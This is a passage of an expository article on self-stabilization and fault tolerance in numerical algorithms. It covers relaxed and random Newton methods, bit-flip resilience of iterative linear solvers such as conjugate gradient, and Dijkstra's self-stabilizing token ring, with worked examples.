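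In *Newton's Method in Practice II*, Randig, Schleicher and Stoll (2017) avoided most of that computation by starting with only 64 estimates. Neighboring estimates move almost in parallel while they are far from the roots, so the program inserted new ones between them only when their paths began to differ. This method found all the roots of polynomials with degrees above one billion on ordinary desktop computers. At degree 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, only 179 runs got stuck in attracting cycles. The polynomials in both studies were unusually quick to evaluate because each is defined by a short repeated formula. Computing times would be longer for a polynomial given as a billion coefficients.

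A fault can leave the estimate anywhere, so a good list of starting points does not help a run that continues from there. The run still has a fairly good chance of converging, because Reinke and colleagues cite a result that, for any polynomial, at least about 72% of points chosen at random from a large enough region converge to a root. For the rest, the program could detect that it is making no progress and restart from the list. Otherwise it needs an update rule that converges from almost every starting point.

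### Shorter steps

An obvious change is to take only part of each Newton step. The relaxed Newton method uses

*z* ← *z* − *h* · *f*(*z*)/*f*′(*z*),

where *h* is a fixed number, often between 0 and 1. Near a root that is not repeated, each update multiplies the error by about 1 − *h*. With *h* = ½ the error halves each time, so the method gives up quadratic convergence.

Shorter steps break the cycle in *z*³ − 2*z* + 2. With *h* = ½, a run from 0 goes to 0.5, 0.95 and 0.27, moves irregularly for about ten more updates, and then approaches −1.769. Shorter steps also seem to make basin boundaries smoother. Wagemakers and colleagues studied a different cubic with *h* from 0.1 to 1.9. The dimension of its boundary was about 1.36 at *h* = 0.7 and lower for smaller *h*, so a small fault would be less likely to change which root the run reaches.

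However, no single value of *h* works for every cubic. Pal (2026) proved this in *Relaxed Newton's Method as a Family of Root-finding Methods* for all values within distance 1 of 1 in the complex plane, the range in which unrepeated roots attract nearby estimates. For each such *h*, Pal constructs a cubic with three distinct roots on which the method has an attracting cycle of two points. With *h* = ½, the cubic is approximately *z*³ − 3*z* + 8.149, and the method alternates between about −0.164 and 1.315. With *h* = 1, the cubic is *z*³ − 2*z* + 2 again, apart from a change of scale.

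Pal also identified polynomials for which no *h* in this range produces an attracting cycle or similar trap. They include all polynomials with exactly two distinct roots and all those of the form *zⁿ* − 1, such as *z*³ − 1. The proofs show that every critical point that an attracting cycle could attract converges to a root instead. Someone who knows that a polynomial belongs to one of these classes can therefore choose *h* for speed. For an unfamiliar cubic, changing *h* may remove one cycle and create another.

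### Why a better formula does not help

Steve Smale asked whether any formula other than Newton's avoids the problem entirely. McMullen (1987) proved in *Families of Rational Maps and Iterative Root-Finding Algorithms* that, within a broad class of methods, none does for polynomials of degree four or more.

Levy (2018), in *The McMullen Map In Positive Characteristic*, defines a purely iterative algorithm as one that uses ordinary arithmetic on a polynomial's coefficients to build an update rule, which is a ratio of two polynomials in *z*, and then applies that rule repeatedly to a single complex number. Newton's method is purely iterative, and so is the relaxed version for any fixed *h*. The paper calls an algorithm generally convergent if it converges to a root from almost every starting point, for almost every polynomial of the given degree. Here "almost every" means all those in an open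 dense set, which has members arbitrarily close to any point and contains a small region around each of its members.

Newton's method is generally convergent for quadratics but not for cubics. A different algorithm does work for cubics. For *z*³ − 1, the rule

*z* ← *z*(*z*³ + 2)/(2*z*³ + 1),

which is Halley's method for that equation, reaches a root from almost every start. To handle other cubics, one uses a Möbius transformation, a map of the form *z* → (*az* + *b*)/(*cz* + *d*). Such a map can take any three distinct points to any other three. One can therefore take the roots of a cubic to the roots of *z*³ − 1, apply Halley's rule there, and map the result back. This does not require knowing the roots in advance. Halley's rule treats the three roots alike, so the combined formula depends only on the cubic's coefficients.

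The same trick fails with four roots. A Möbius transformation preserves the cross-ratio of four points, which for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* is (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *d*)/((*b* − *c*)(*a* − *d*)). Most pairs of quartics have roots with different cross-ratios, so no Möbius transformation takes the roots of one to the roots of the other. McMullen's proof shows that a generally convergent algorithm would have to use this trick.

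Suppose a generally convergent algorithm for quartics exists, and consider any cycle of its update rule. The cycle's multiplier is the factor by which one trip around the cycle magnifies a small displacement. A cycle attracts nearby points if its multiplier is smaller than 1 in size, as with the cycle between 0 and 1 above, whose multiplier is 0. The multiplier is an algebraic function of the quartic's coefficients, and a nonconstant algebraic function takes nearly every complex value. If the multiplier were not constant, some quartics would therefore give the cycle a multiplier smaller than 1 in size, and so would all quartics close to them. The algorithm would fail on that whole region, which contradicts the assumption, so the multiplier must be constant. The same reasoning applies to the roots, whose multipliers can never rise above 1 in size.

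The hard part is showing what follows when all the multipliers stay constant. The abstract of McMullen's 1985 dissertation, which has the same title, gives the result for families of rules that change without any such bifurcation. Either Möbius transformations turn all the rules in such a family into one another, or the rules come from repeated addition on complex tori, which are doughnut-shaped surfaces. Rules built from tori have no attracting points, so they cannot converge to roots. That leaves Möbius transformations, which would have to take the roots of one quartic to the roots of another. The cross-ratio makes this impossible for most pairs of quartics, and the same argument applies to any four roots of a higher-degree polynomial.

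The theorem covers only methods that update a single number by one fixed rule, using ordinary arithmetic. It does not apply to the Weierstrass method, which updates estimates of all *d* roots together. That method works well in practice, but Reinke and colleagues used computer algebra to show that it is not generally convergent either. It has attracting cycles of length four for every polynomial sufficiently close to *z*³ + *z* + 180.

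### Random steps

Another way around the theorem is to change the rule from one step to the next. Sumi (2016), in *Negativity of Lyapunov Exponents and Convergence of Generic Random Polynomial Dynamical Systems*, analyzed the update

*z* ← *z* − λ · *f*(*z*)/*f*′(*z*),

which is the relaxed method with a new random complex factor λ at every step. The theorem requires the program to draw each factor independently from the same distribution, which must satisfy three conditions:

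- The distribution assigns zero probability to any set of zero area, so it cannot favor particular points or curves.
- All the factors lie within some fixed distance *r* of 1, where *r* is less than 1.
- The factors can fall anywhere in the disk of radius ½ around 1, and in a slightly larger region around that disk.

Choosing λ uniformly from the disk of radius 0.6 around 1 satisfies all three conditions for any polynomial. Under these conditions, the method converges to a root with probability 1 for every polynomial of degree two or more, from every starting point except those where the slope is zero but the polynomial is not. At those points the update would divide by zero. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* − 1 of them.

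The random factors disrupt cycles without disturbing the roots. At a root, *f* is zero, so the step is zero whatever the value of λ. Near an unrepeated root, each update multiplies the error by about 1 − λ, whose size is at most *r*. In the cycle of *z*³ − 2*z* + 2, the steps have length 1, so the random factor can move the estimate well away from the cycle. From 0, the next estimate is λ. Ordinary Newton's method would stay in the cycle only if that estimate were within about 0.02 of 1. A factor drawn uniformly from the disk of radius 0.6 falls that close only about once in a thousand draws.

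The randomness has to be large. If all the factors were within 0.001 of 1, a run that started at 0 would stay close to the cycle forever, because the cycle attracts nearby points and would correct each small deviation. Sumi observes that large noise makes such cycles collapse. The randomness also slows convergence, so errors shrink by a roughly constant factor on average. The root that the method reaches depends on the random draws, so a second run from the same start may give a different root.

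McMullen's theorem is compatible with Sumi's because it concerns methods that apply a single rule at every step. The factors need not be unpredictable, since Sumi also proves that, for a given polynomial, almost any one sequence of factors works from almost every start. A program could therefore draw the sequence once and use it for every run. But the sequence must not repeat. If it repeated after *k* steps, combining those *k* updates would give a single ratio of polynomials to iterate. McMullen's theorem would then apply, and the method would not be generally convergent for quartics. This includes any program whose pseudorandom number generator eventually starts over, though with a very long period the failures would probably be too rare to notice.

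Because the random draws are fresh and independent, the estimate left by a transient fault acts as a new starting point. The random method therefore recovers with probability 1, unless the fault leaves the estimate on one of the few excluded points. This is close to self-stabilization with the set of all roots as the target, but the method only approaches a root, and there is no fixed limit on how long that takes.

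## Linear solvers hit by memory errors

A contraction is an update rule that reduces the distance between any two states to at most *q* times its previous value, for some fixed *q* below 1. Unlike Sumi's random method, it has a limit on how long it takes to recover from a fault, which depends on *q* and the size of the fault. Several standard programs for solving large systems of linear equations are contractions or behave much like them. Simulations of oceans, the atmosphere and fluid flow rely on such programs, often on machines with thousands of processors, where memory errors are a practical concern.

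### Contractions and noise

Stefan Banach's contraction theorem, published in 1922, states that a contraction *f* on the real numbers, or on lists of real numbers, has exactly one fixed point, and that applying *f* repeatedly converges to it from any start. Each step is at most *q* times as long as the one before, where *q* < 1. If the first step has length *s*, the whole path is no longer than *s*(1 + *q* + *q*² + …) = *s*/(1 − *q*), so the states approach a limit, and *f* maps that limit to itself. There can't be two fixed points, because *f* would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place.

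Now suppose that an error of size at most ε disturbs every step. If *d* is the distance to the fixed point, the next distance is at most *qd* + ε. After *n* steps, starting from *d*₀, it is at most

*qⁿd*₀ + ε(1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*ⁿ⁻¹).

The first term tends to zero and the second never exceeds ε/(1 − *q*), so the distance settles at or below ε/(1 − *q*). The set of states within that distance also satisfies closure despite the noise, because *q* · ε/(1 − *q*) + ε equals ε/(1 − *q*).

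For *q* = 0.5 the bound is 2ε. The halving program with 1 added after every step settles at 2, so it reaches this bound exactly. Near √2, Flint's program has *q* = 0.984, which gives a bound of 62.5ε. Rounding there adds an error of up to about half the gap between neighboring floating-point numbers, so the bound is about 31 gaps, which matches the band where the program gets stuck.

### The cost of one fault

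Suppose a fault moves the estimate by δ when it is at distance *d* from the fixed point. The new distance is at most *d* + δ, and the number of steps needed to get back to *d* is at most

ln(1 + δ/*d*) / ln(1/*q*),

rounded up. A fault a million times larger than the current error costs 20 steps when *q* = 0.5 and 857 when *q* = 0.984. The same fault is more expensive late in a run, because *d* is smaller by then. With *q* = 0.5, a fault of size 1 costs one step if the error is 1, but 20 steps if the error is down to 10⁻⁶.

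Even after an enormous fault, a contraction recovers in a finite number of steps if the corrupted value is still an ordinary number. In the 64-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 2¹⁰²³, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. If the error was 10⁻⁶ before the flip, returning to that level would take about 1,043 steps with *q* = 0.5 and about 44,800 with *q* = 0.984. But the same flip turns 1 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN ("not a number", an undefined result). Further updates don't turn either back into an ordinary number, so even a contraction needs a check for both.

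### Solvers that need only the current estimate

A system of linear equations has the form *Ax* = *b*, where *A* is a table of known coefficients (a matrix), *b* is a list of known numbers (a vector) and *x* is the vector of unknowns. Take the two equations

2*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 6 and *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 0,

whose solution is (4, −2). The Jacobi method solves each equation for one unknown, using the old value of the other. The new *x*₁ is (6 − *x*₂)/2 and the new *x*₂ is −*x*₁/2. Each new error is half the size of the other unknown's old error, so the larger of the two errors at least halves and *q* is 0.5. If a fault changes the estimate (3, 0) to (3, 10), the next estimates are (−2, −1.5), (3.75, 1) and (2.5, −1.875), and the run converges to (4, −2) as it would have anyway.

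*Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models* (2018) describes the Jacobi method as naturally self-stabilizing, as long as faults don't change *A*. The paper introduces Leto, a system for verifying programs that run on unreliable hardware, and applies it to a Jacobi program whose multiplications can be off by a limited percentage. The program repeats a multiplication reliably whenever the product is large enough for such an error to matter. Leto proves that *A* stays intact and that a fault changes each unknown by no more than a set amount. The number of extra iterations then grows only with the logarithm of the error, as in the formula above.

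Steepest descent works when *A* is symmetric and all its eigenvalues are positive. (Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along certain special directions.) Solving *Ax* = *b* is then the same as minimizing the function ½ *x*·*Ax* − *b*·*x*, where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The steepest downhill direction is the residual *r* = *b* − *Ax*, which is zero only at the solution. The method moves from *x* to *x* + α*r*, with

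α = (*r*·*r*)/(*r*·*Ar*),

which is the lowest point along that line.

Its speed depends on the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. If *e* is the error, each step multiplies √(*e*·*Ae*) by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). The example has eigenvalues 3 and 1, so this factor is 0.5. A condition number of 124, which is modest for a real problem, gives a factor of 0.984.

If the program recomputes the residual *r* from the estimate *x* at every step, a corrupted estimate is just a new starting point. A common shortcut instead updates *r* by subtracting α*Ar* from it, which saves one multiplication by *A* per step. The residual is then part of the state, and a fault can leave it different from *b* − *Ax*. The steepest descent program in *Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models* uses this shortcut, so it needs a repair step that recomputes *r*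 as *b* − *Ax*.

### Conjugate gradient

The conjugate gradient method is the usual choice for large systems of this kind because it is much faster than steepest descent. With κ = 124, the standard worst-case bounds are about 143 steps per correct decimal digit for steepest descent and about 13 for conjugate gradient. Conjugate gradient is faster because each new direction *p* is conjugate to every earlier direction *p*′, meaning that *p*·*Ap*′ = 0. Progress along one direction then does not undo progress along another, and in exact arithmetic the method solves a system with *n* unknowns in at most *n* steps.

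The state consists of the estimate *x*, the residual *r* and the direction *p*. At the start, *r* and *p* both equal *b* − *Ax*. Each step does the following:

1. Compute *w* = *Ap* and α = (*r*·*r*)/(*p*·*w*).
2. Add α*p* to *x* and subtract α*w* from *r*.
3. Set β to the new *r*·*r* divided by the old one, and replace *p* with *r* + β*p*.

On the example, starting from (0, 0), it needs two steps.

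| | Estimate *x* | Residual *r* | Direction *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| After step 1 | (3, 0) | (0, −3) | (1.5, −3) |
| After step 2 | (4, −2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Suppose that after step 1 a fault changes the estimate to (3, 10), the same fault from which the Jacobi method recovered. The fault does not affect the residual or direction, so step 2 adds (1, −2) as before. The estimate becomes (4, 8) and the residual becomes (0, 0), so the program stops and returns this estimate, but the true value of *b* − *Ax* there is (−10, −20).

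More steps of conjugate gradient would not remove the residual gap, which is the stored *r* minus the true residual *b* − *Ax*. Each step subtracts α*Ap* from both, so in exact arithmetic the gap never changes. If the stored residual goes to zero, the true one goes to minus the gap. In a contraction with factor *q* < 1, an error made *k* steps ago has shrunk to at most *qᵏ* times its original size, but in conjugate gradient every error in the gap remains at full size.

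A fault in the direction causes a different failure. If it flips the sign of one entry after step 1, *p* becomes (1.5, 3). The length of the residual then goes from 3 to 5.4, 10.5 and 20.7, and it continues to roughly double at each step. The formula for α is correct only if *p*·*r* equals *r*·*r*. After this fault *p*·*r* is −9 and *r*·*r* is 9, so their ratio *c* is −1 instead of 1. Writing *r*′ and *p*′ for the next residual and direction, the update rules give

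*r*′·*p* = *r*·*p* − *r*·*r* = (*c* − 1)(*r*·*r*)

*p*′·*r*′ = *r*′·*r*′ + β(*r*′·*p*) = *c*(*r*′·*r*′).

The ratio stays at −1 forever, so every later step goes uphill.

### What happens when researchers flip bits

Bronevetsky and de Supinski (2008), in *Soft Error Vulnerability of Iterative Linear Algebra Methods*, tested many users' belief that iterative solvers were immune to most memory errors because these methods start from a poor guess anyway. They ran six solvers from a standard library on ten large matrices from real applications, with 500 trials for each combination. In each trial, they flipped one random bit in the solver's data at a random time. A run counted as successful if it converged with an error at most 10% larger than that of a fault-free run.

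Silent corruption, where the solver finished normally with a worse answer, occurred in 4% to 18% of runs, depending on the solver. Another 2% to 10% took at least ten times as long as normal, most often with conjugate gradient. A further 10% to 12% crashed. Successful runs took between 1% less and 10% more time than usual, on average.

The main reason is that most of the memory holds the matrix. Its values took up 55% of the data, and the indices that record their positions took up another 29%. A flip in an index can make the program access memory it does not own and crash. A flip in a value changes the equations. In the example, one flipped bit turns the first 2 into a 4, and the Jacobi method then converges to about (1.71, −0.86), the solution of the altered system. The contraction theorem assumes that the update rule stays the same, so these results do not contradict it. But the users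 were still wrong, because a random fault is much more likely to hit the matrix than the estimate.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes a study that injected one, two or four bit flips at a time into conjugate gradient and a related solver. More than half of the errors had no effect, and the laboratory concluded that iterative methods are naturally resilient. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the rates that Bronevetsky and de Supinski report imply that at least 60% of single flips did conjugate gradient no harm. Whether that is good enough depends on how often faults occur and how much a wrong answer matters. Bronevetsky and de Supinski estimated that a program running such solvers all day on a thousand processors would have a 0.02% to 0.11% chance of a silently wrong result, and remarked that most scientists would find even that troubling.

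In *On soft errors in the Conjugate Gradient method* (2018), Agullo, Cools and colleagues studied faults during the computation itself, leaving the matrix intact. In several million runs, they corrupted one entry of a vector just before an operation and restored it afterward, so only the operation's result was wrong. They varied which entry was corrupted, which of its 64 bits flipped and when the fault occurred. They counted a run as converged if it reached the required accuracy with at most 50% more iterations than normal.

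Bit flips in the low-order digits did no harm. Flips in the exponent or the leading digits often prevented convergence, especially when the required residual was 10⁻¹⁰ times the size of *b* rather than 10⁻⁵. In the exponent, changing a 0 to a 1 was worse than the reverse, because it can multiply a number by a huge factor, while the reverse changes the number by less than its own size.

Early faults did more damage than late ones, the opposite of what happens with a contraction. The residual gap helps explain why. If a fault adds an error to the product *Ap*, the gap permanently changes by α times that error. The search directions generally get shorter as the run approaches the solution, so flipping the same bit later usually leaves a smaller gap.

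The researchers were more surprised that faults in the preconditioner did less harm than faults in the multiplication by *A*. A preconditioner is an approximate solver that takes little computation, and conjugate gradient applies it at every step to choose better directions. The researchers left a full explanation to later work, but the update rules suggest one. A faulty preconditioner produces a bad direction, but the estimate and residual are both updated consistently along it, so the residual still matches the estimate. The run slows somewhat but can still reach the right answer.

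### Self-stabilizing conjugate gradient

In *Self-stabilizing iterative solvers*, Sao and Vuduc (2013) used the idea of self-stabilization, from Dijkstra's work on distributed control, to repair both steepest descent and conjugate gradient. In a short summary of the work, they describe a general recipe. One treats the solver's variables as its state and finds a condition that must hold at each iteration for the solver to converge. One then adds a mechanism that brings any state that violates the condition back to one that meets it within a fixed number of iterations, without having to detect that a fault occurred.

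For conjugate gradient, the mechanism is a correction step that replaces the ordinary step at regular intervals. *Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models* gives its formulas:

1. Recompute *r* = *b* − *Ax* and *w* = *Ap*.
2. Set α = (*r*·*p*)/(*p*·*w*), then add α*p* to *x* and subtract α*w* from *r*.
3. Set β = −(*r*·*w*)/(*p*·*w*), using the new *r*, and replace *p* with *r* + β*p*.

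Recomputing the residual removes any difference between the stored residual and the true one. The new formula for α gives the step to the lowest point along *p*, whichever way *p* points, and the new formula for β makes the next direction conjugate to *p* even if *p* is corrupt. Without faults, both formulas give the same values as the ordinary ones, apart from rounding.

Both faults in the example are now harmless. After the fault that changed the estimate to (3, 10), the correction step computes the true residual, (−10, −23), and moves the estimate to (9, −2). The next ordinary step reaches (4, −2) exactly. After the fault in the direction, the correction step computes α = −2/7, so it moves backward along the corrupt direction, and the next ordinary step again reaches (4, −2).

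With more unknowns, recovery takes longer, but the progress of each step has a guaranteed minimum. After a correction, *p*·*r* equals *r*·*r*, and *p* is conjugate to the previous direction *p*₀. Since *r* = *p* − β*p*₀, it follows that

*r*·*Ar* = *p*·*Ap* + β²(*p*₀·*Ap*₀),

so *p*·*Ap* is at most *r*·*Ar*. A step along *p* lowers the function being minimized by (*r*·*r*)²/(2 *p*·*Ap*), while a steepest descent step lowers it by (*r*·*r*)²/(2 *r*·*Ar*). The step along *p* therefore does at least as well. Ordinary steps preserve these relations, so until the next fault the solver always makes at least as much progress as steepest descent would from the same estimate.

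Sao and Vuduc base their proof on the Zoutendijk condition, a general result about methods that move downhill. It guarantees convergence as long as the search directions do not become nearly perpendicular to the direction of steepest descent. They show that their solver can converge while faults continue, if the faults meet specific assumptions and corrections are frequent enough.

Some of the computation still has to be reliable. The correction step must produce correct results, and the program must check for NaN and infinity, because the formulas cannot repair those. The matrix *A*, the vector *b* and the counter that triggers the corrections must also stay intact. The version in *Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models* performs the correction's multiplications by *A* twice and repeats them until the two results agree, so they don't need special hardware.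 This works if a fault never produces the same wrong result in both copies.

Sao and Vuduc tested convergence and overhead for several types and rates of faults. The formulas give a rough estimate of the overhead. A correction multiplies by *A* twice instead of once, so one correction in every ten steps adds about 10% to the number of multiplications, or 30% if the program duplicates both products. Tremodeux, Agullo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fault-tolerant numerical iterative algorithms at scale* that the effect on convergence is harder to predict. After a fault, the correction makes the new direction conjugate only to the latest one, so the solver loses the advantage it had built up over many steps. With κ = 124, it could at worst slow from about 13 steps per digit of accuracy to about 143.

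### Running most of the solver unreliably

Another design puts a reliable outer solver around an unreliable inner one. *Evaluating the Impact of SDC on the GMRES Iterative Solver* (2013) explains that if the program spends most of its time in the inner solver, only a small part of the work has to be reliable. GMRES, a solver that also handles nonsymmetric matrices, has a variant called Flexible GMRES that allows the preconditioner to change from one step to the next. Flexible GMRES can therefore use the inner solver as its preconditioner, and a fault in the inner solver then has the same effect on the outer one as a change of preconditioner.

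Elliott, Hoemmen and Mueller, in *Tolerating Silent Data Corruption in Opaque Preconditioners*, tested this design with faults much worse than a flipped bit. They made entire processes return their part of the preconditioner's output in scrambled order, sometimes also multiplied by a constant. For one difficult nonsymmetric problem at large scale, the worst case required 22% extra work, and detecting faults and rolling back reduced this to 1.8%. They avoided conjugate gradient as the outer solver because a fault can make the problem appear nonsymmetric, which can make the method behave very badly.

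The noise bound for contractions requires the error in each step to be at most ε, but a flipped exponent bit can easily cause a larger error. A program can impose a limit by rejecting results that are too large to be correct. *Resilient Iterative Linear Solvers Running Through Errors* (Elliott, 2015) recommends treating every fault as a numerical error of unlimited size and using "sanity" checks that take little computation to bound or discard it. Elliott argues that these checks are worthwhile even on perfectly reliable hardware.

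### Detectors, checksums and checkpoints

A program can also save copies of its state, called checkpoints, and return to the latest one when it detects an error. Unlike the correction step, this restores all the vectors, so conjugate gradient keeps its speed. But a silent error can go unnoticed for some time. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015) identifies this delay as the key problem. Any checkpoint saved during the delay contains the error too.

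For conjugate gradient, Agullo and colleagues propose two checks. The first recomputes *b* − *Ax* from time to time and raises an alarm if the residual gap is larger than rounding could explain. The second checks that α is greater than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, as implied by a theorem in the original 1952 paper on the method. In the example, this limit is 1/3. Only the first check catches the fault in the estimate, which opens a gap of (10, 20) but leaves α at its normal value of 2/3. The fault in the direction leaves the gap at zero, but only the second check catches it because α is 2/7, below the limit.

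A checksum can detect errors in the multiplication by *A*. The program adds up each column of *A* in advance. The entries of *Ap* must then add up to the dot product of these column sums with *p*. In the example the column sums are (3, 3), so for *p* = (1.5, −3) the entries of *Ap* should add up to −4.5, and they do. Rounding makes the two totals differ slightly, so the program has to allow some difference. Allowing a larger difference reduces false alarms but lets more real faults go undetected.

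Protection can slow a solver considerably. The most effective combination that Bronevetsky and de Supinski tried made silent corruption 133 times rarer but added 143% to the running time. Another added 3.4% and reduced the rate of corruption by a third. Many combinations were worse than no protection because they made the program run longer, which left more time for faults to occur.

Tremodeux and colleagues calculated how often to use each of three protections: a detector for arithmetic errors, checksums for flipped bits in memory, and checkpoints on permanent storage for crashes. The program runs a few iterations and then checks the arithmetic. After several such rounds, it checks the memory and saves its vectors locally. After many local saves, it saves everything to permanent storage. A computer can search for the best schedule using a formula for the expected running time.

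In one scenario, based on a published simulation with 3.6 trillion unknowns on 3,000 computing nodes, each iteration takes 13 seconds. If, on average, the machine crashes every four hours, has a memory error every two hours and has an arithmetic error every 12 minutes, the best schedule checks the arithmetic after every 3 iterations, checks the memory after every 6 and saves everything after every 132. The program then takes less than 1.5 times as long as it would without protection on an error-free machine. Doing all the checks and saves after every iteration would make it more than 16 times slower.

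In another scenario, with 20,000 nodes and iterations of 110 seconds, the best schedule is to run both checks after every iteration but save everything only every 23 iterations. The checks take little time compared with repeating an iteration, while a full save takes nine minutes.

These figures come from a mathematical model, not from experiments with injected faults, and the model assumes that the checks never miss an error. If a check missed one, the program could save a corrupt checkpoint and return to it after later errors. A self-stabilizing solver does not have this weakness, because it recomputes the residual from *A*, *b* and whatever estimate it has.

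## Dijkstra's self-stabilizing token ring

A linear solver is easier to repair than many other systems because one program can read its entire state. Dijkstra studied networks in which each machine can read only its own memory and that of its neighbors, so no machine can inspect the whole state and correct it.

Suppose the machines share a printer that only one of them may use at a time. A common solution is to arrange them in a ring and have them pass around a token that lets its holder print. In the simplest version, each machine stores one bit that records whether it has the token. If a fault clears the holder's bit, the token is gone and every machine waits forever. If a fault sets the bit in a second machine, two tokens circulate and two machines may print at once. Dijkstra wrote in 1974 that every such design he knew could stay in a wrong state forever once an error had put it there,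 and usually did.

### The definition

In Dijkstra's model, a machine has a privilege when its own state and its neighbors' states satisfy a certain condition. Having a privilege corresponds to holding the token. The scheduler picks one privileged machine at a time, and that machine makes a move, which changes its state in a way that depends only on its own state and its neighbors'. The designer also has to specify which states of the whole system are legitimate, subject to four requirements:

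1. In every legitimate state, at least one machine is privileged.
2. Every possible move from a legitimate state leads to a legitimate state.
3. Every privilege occurs in at least one legitimate state.
4. From any legitimate state, some sequence of moves leads to any other.

The first requirement rules out a ring that has halted. The second is closure. The third rules out a ring in which some machine can never act while the ring is working properly.

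The system is self-stabilizing if, from every initial state and whatever the scheduler picks, some machine is always privileged and the system reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves. Dijkstra set aside the case where every state is legitimate, because the system then meets the second condition trivially. Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap for much the same reason.

Dijkstra wrote that, as far as he knew, whether any nontrivial self-stabilizing system existed had been an open question for more than a year. An earlier manuscript, *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (Dijkstra, 1973), describes how he alternated for many months between looking for a solution and trying to prove that none existed. The published paper settled the question in less than two pages. Lamport (2021), in *Dijkstra Book Chapter on Concurrent Algorithms*, recalls that the paper went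 almost unnoticed until 1983, when he praised it in a talk to distributed computing researchers.

### The rules

The simplest of the paper's three solutions has *N* + 1 machines, numbered from 0 to *N* around a ring. Each stores a number from 0 to *K* − 1 and can read the number of its left neighbor. The left neighbor of machine 0 is machine *N*.

- Machine 0 is privileged when its number equals its left neighbor's. Its move adds 1 to its number, going back to 0 after *K* − 1.
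- Every other machine is privileged when its number differs from its left neighbor's. Its move copies the left neighbor's number.

For the legitimate states, Dijkstra chose those in which exactly one machine is privileged.

The 1973 manuscript explains how Dijkstra arrived at the rules. Numbers that wrap around have no largest value, so he could not expect to find a proof in which some maximum keeps falling. He based the privileges on equality instead. Each of machines 1 to *N* has a privilege exactly when its number differs from its left neighbor's, so if none of them has one, all the numbers in the ring are equal. He therefore gave machine 0 a privilege when its number equals machine *N*'s, so that at least one machine always has a privilege. Machine 0 had to be different because a ring of identical machines could stay symmetrical forever.

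### A run on four machines

In a ring of four machines with *K* = 4, a fault might leave the state (0, 2, 1, 0), listed from machine 0 to machine 3. Machine 0 is privileged because machine 3 also holds 0. The other three are privileged because each differs from its left neighbor, so all four could use the printer.

| Move | Machine that moves | State afterward | Privileged machines |
|---|---|---|---|
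| Start | | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 2, 1, 0) | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 3 | (1, 2, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 2 | (1, 2, 2, 1) | 0, 1, 3 |
| 4 | 1 | (1, 1, 2, 1) | 0, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 0 | (2, 1, 2, 1) | 1, 2, 3 |
| 6 | 3 | (2, 1, 2, 2) | 0, 1, 2 |
| 7 | 2 | (2, 1, 1, 2) | 0, 1, 3 |
| 8 | 1 | (2, 2, 1, 2) | 0, 2, 3 |
| 9 | 0 | (3, 2, 1, 2) | 1, 2, 3 |
| 10 | 3 | (3, 2, 1, 1) | 1, 2 |
| 11 | 2 | (3, 2, 2, 1) | 1, 3 |
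| 12 | 1 | (3, 3, 2, 1) | 2, 3 |
| 13 | 3 | (3, 3, 2, 2) | 2 |

After move 13, only machine 2 is privileged. It copies the value 3, then machine 3 does the same. Machine 0 then goes from 3 to 0, and the single privilege continues around the ring.

The starting state and the first twelve moves come from PADEC, a library by Altisen, Corbineau and Devismes of machine-checked proofs about self-stabilizing algorithms. They chose this schedule to make recovery as slow as possible. From the same start, a scheduler that picked machine 1 and then machine 2 would take two moves to bring the ring to (0, 0, 0, 0), which has one privilege.

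### Why the ring always recovers

Fokkink, Hoepman and Pang give short proofs of the necessary facts in *A Note on K-State Self-Stabilization in a Ring with K = N*. The first is that some machine is always privileged. If none of machines 1 to *N* is privileged, each matches its left neighbor, so all the numbers are equal. Machine 0 then matches machine *N* and is privileged.

Closure follows from what one move can change. A machine that moves loses its privilege. Machine 0 no longer matches machine *N* after adding 1 (assuming *K* is at least 2), and any other machine now matches its left neighbor. Apart from the machine that moved, only its right neighbor reads the changed number, so no other machine can gain or lose a privilege. Each move removes one privilege and creates at most one, so the total never rises. If the ring has only one privilege, the move must pass it to the right neighbor,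 because some machine always has one.

To prove convergence, suppose first that *K* is at least *N* + 1. Machines 1 to *N* hold at most *N* different numbers, so at least one of the *K* possible numbers, *x*, is missing from them. These machines only copy, so none of them can acquire *x* until machine 0 has it. Machine 0 goes through all the numbers in order, so it either holds *x* already or eventually reaches it.

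At that point, machine 0 cannot move until machine *N* also holds *x*. *x* can get there only if machine 1 copies it from machine 0, machine 2 copies it from machine 1, and so on around the ring. By the time machine *N* has it, every machine holds *x*, and only machine 0 is privileged. In the table, the missing number is 3. Machine 0 reaches it on move 9 and cannot move again until the 3 has gone all the way around.

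The argument assumes that machine 0 keeps moving. That assumption also needs a proof, because a hostile scheduler might try to prevent machine 0 from moving by always picking other machines.

### Variant functions

Such a proof usually uses a variant function, like the decreasing estimate in Appel and Bertot's square root program. If every move outside the target set lowers a whole number that is never negative, the system must reach the target set.

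The aim is to show that the scheduler must eventually pick machine 0. Each other machine has a weight equal to its distance to machine 0, going right, so machine *N* has weight 1, machine *N* − 1 has weight 2, and machine 1 has weight *N*. *W* is the sum of the weights of the privileged machines other than machine 0.

When one of these machines moves, *W* loses that machine's weight and gains at most the weight of its right neighbor, which is one less. When machine *N* moves, *W* loses 1 and gains nothing, because *W* excludes machine 0. Either way, *W* falls by at least 1. It is never more than 1 + 2 + … + *N*, or *N*(*N* + 1)/2, so after at most that many moves none of machines 1 to *N* is privileged and the scheduler has to pick machine 0.

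A variant function lets one check single moves instead of following whole runs. Lamport says it is dangerous to reason about all possible runs of a distributed program, because it is hard to think of them all. He regards proofs in Dijkstra's style as informal explanations by today's standards.

### How long recovery takes

*W* alone does not prove that the ring recovers, because a move by machine 0 can raise *W*, as move 5 in the table does, from 3 to 6. A possible remedy, based on the missing-number argument, is to add a term for how far machine 0 still has to count.

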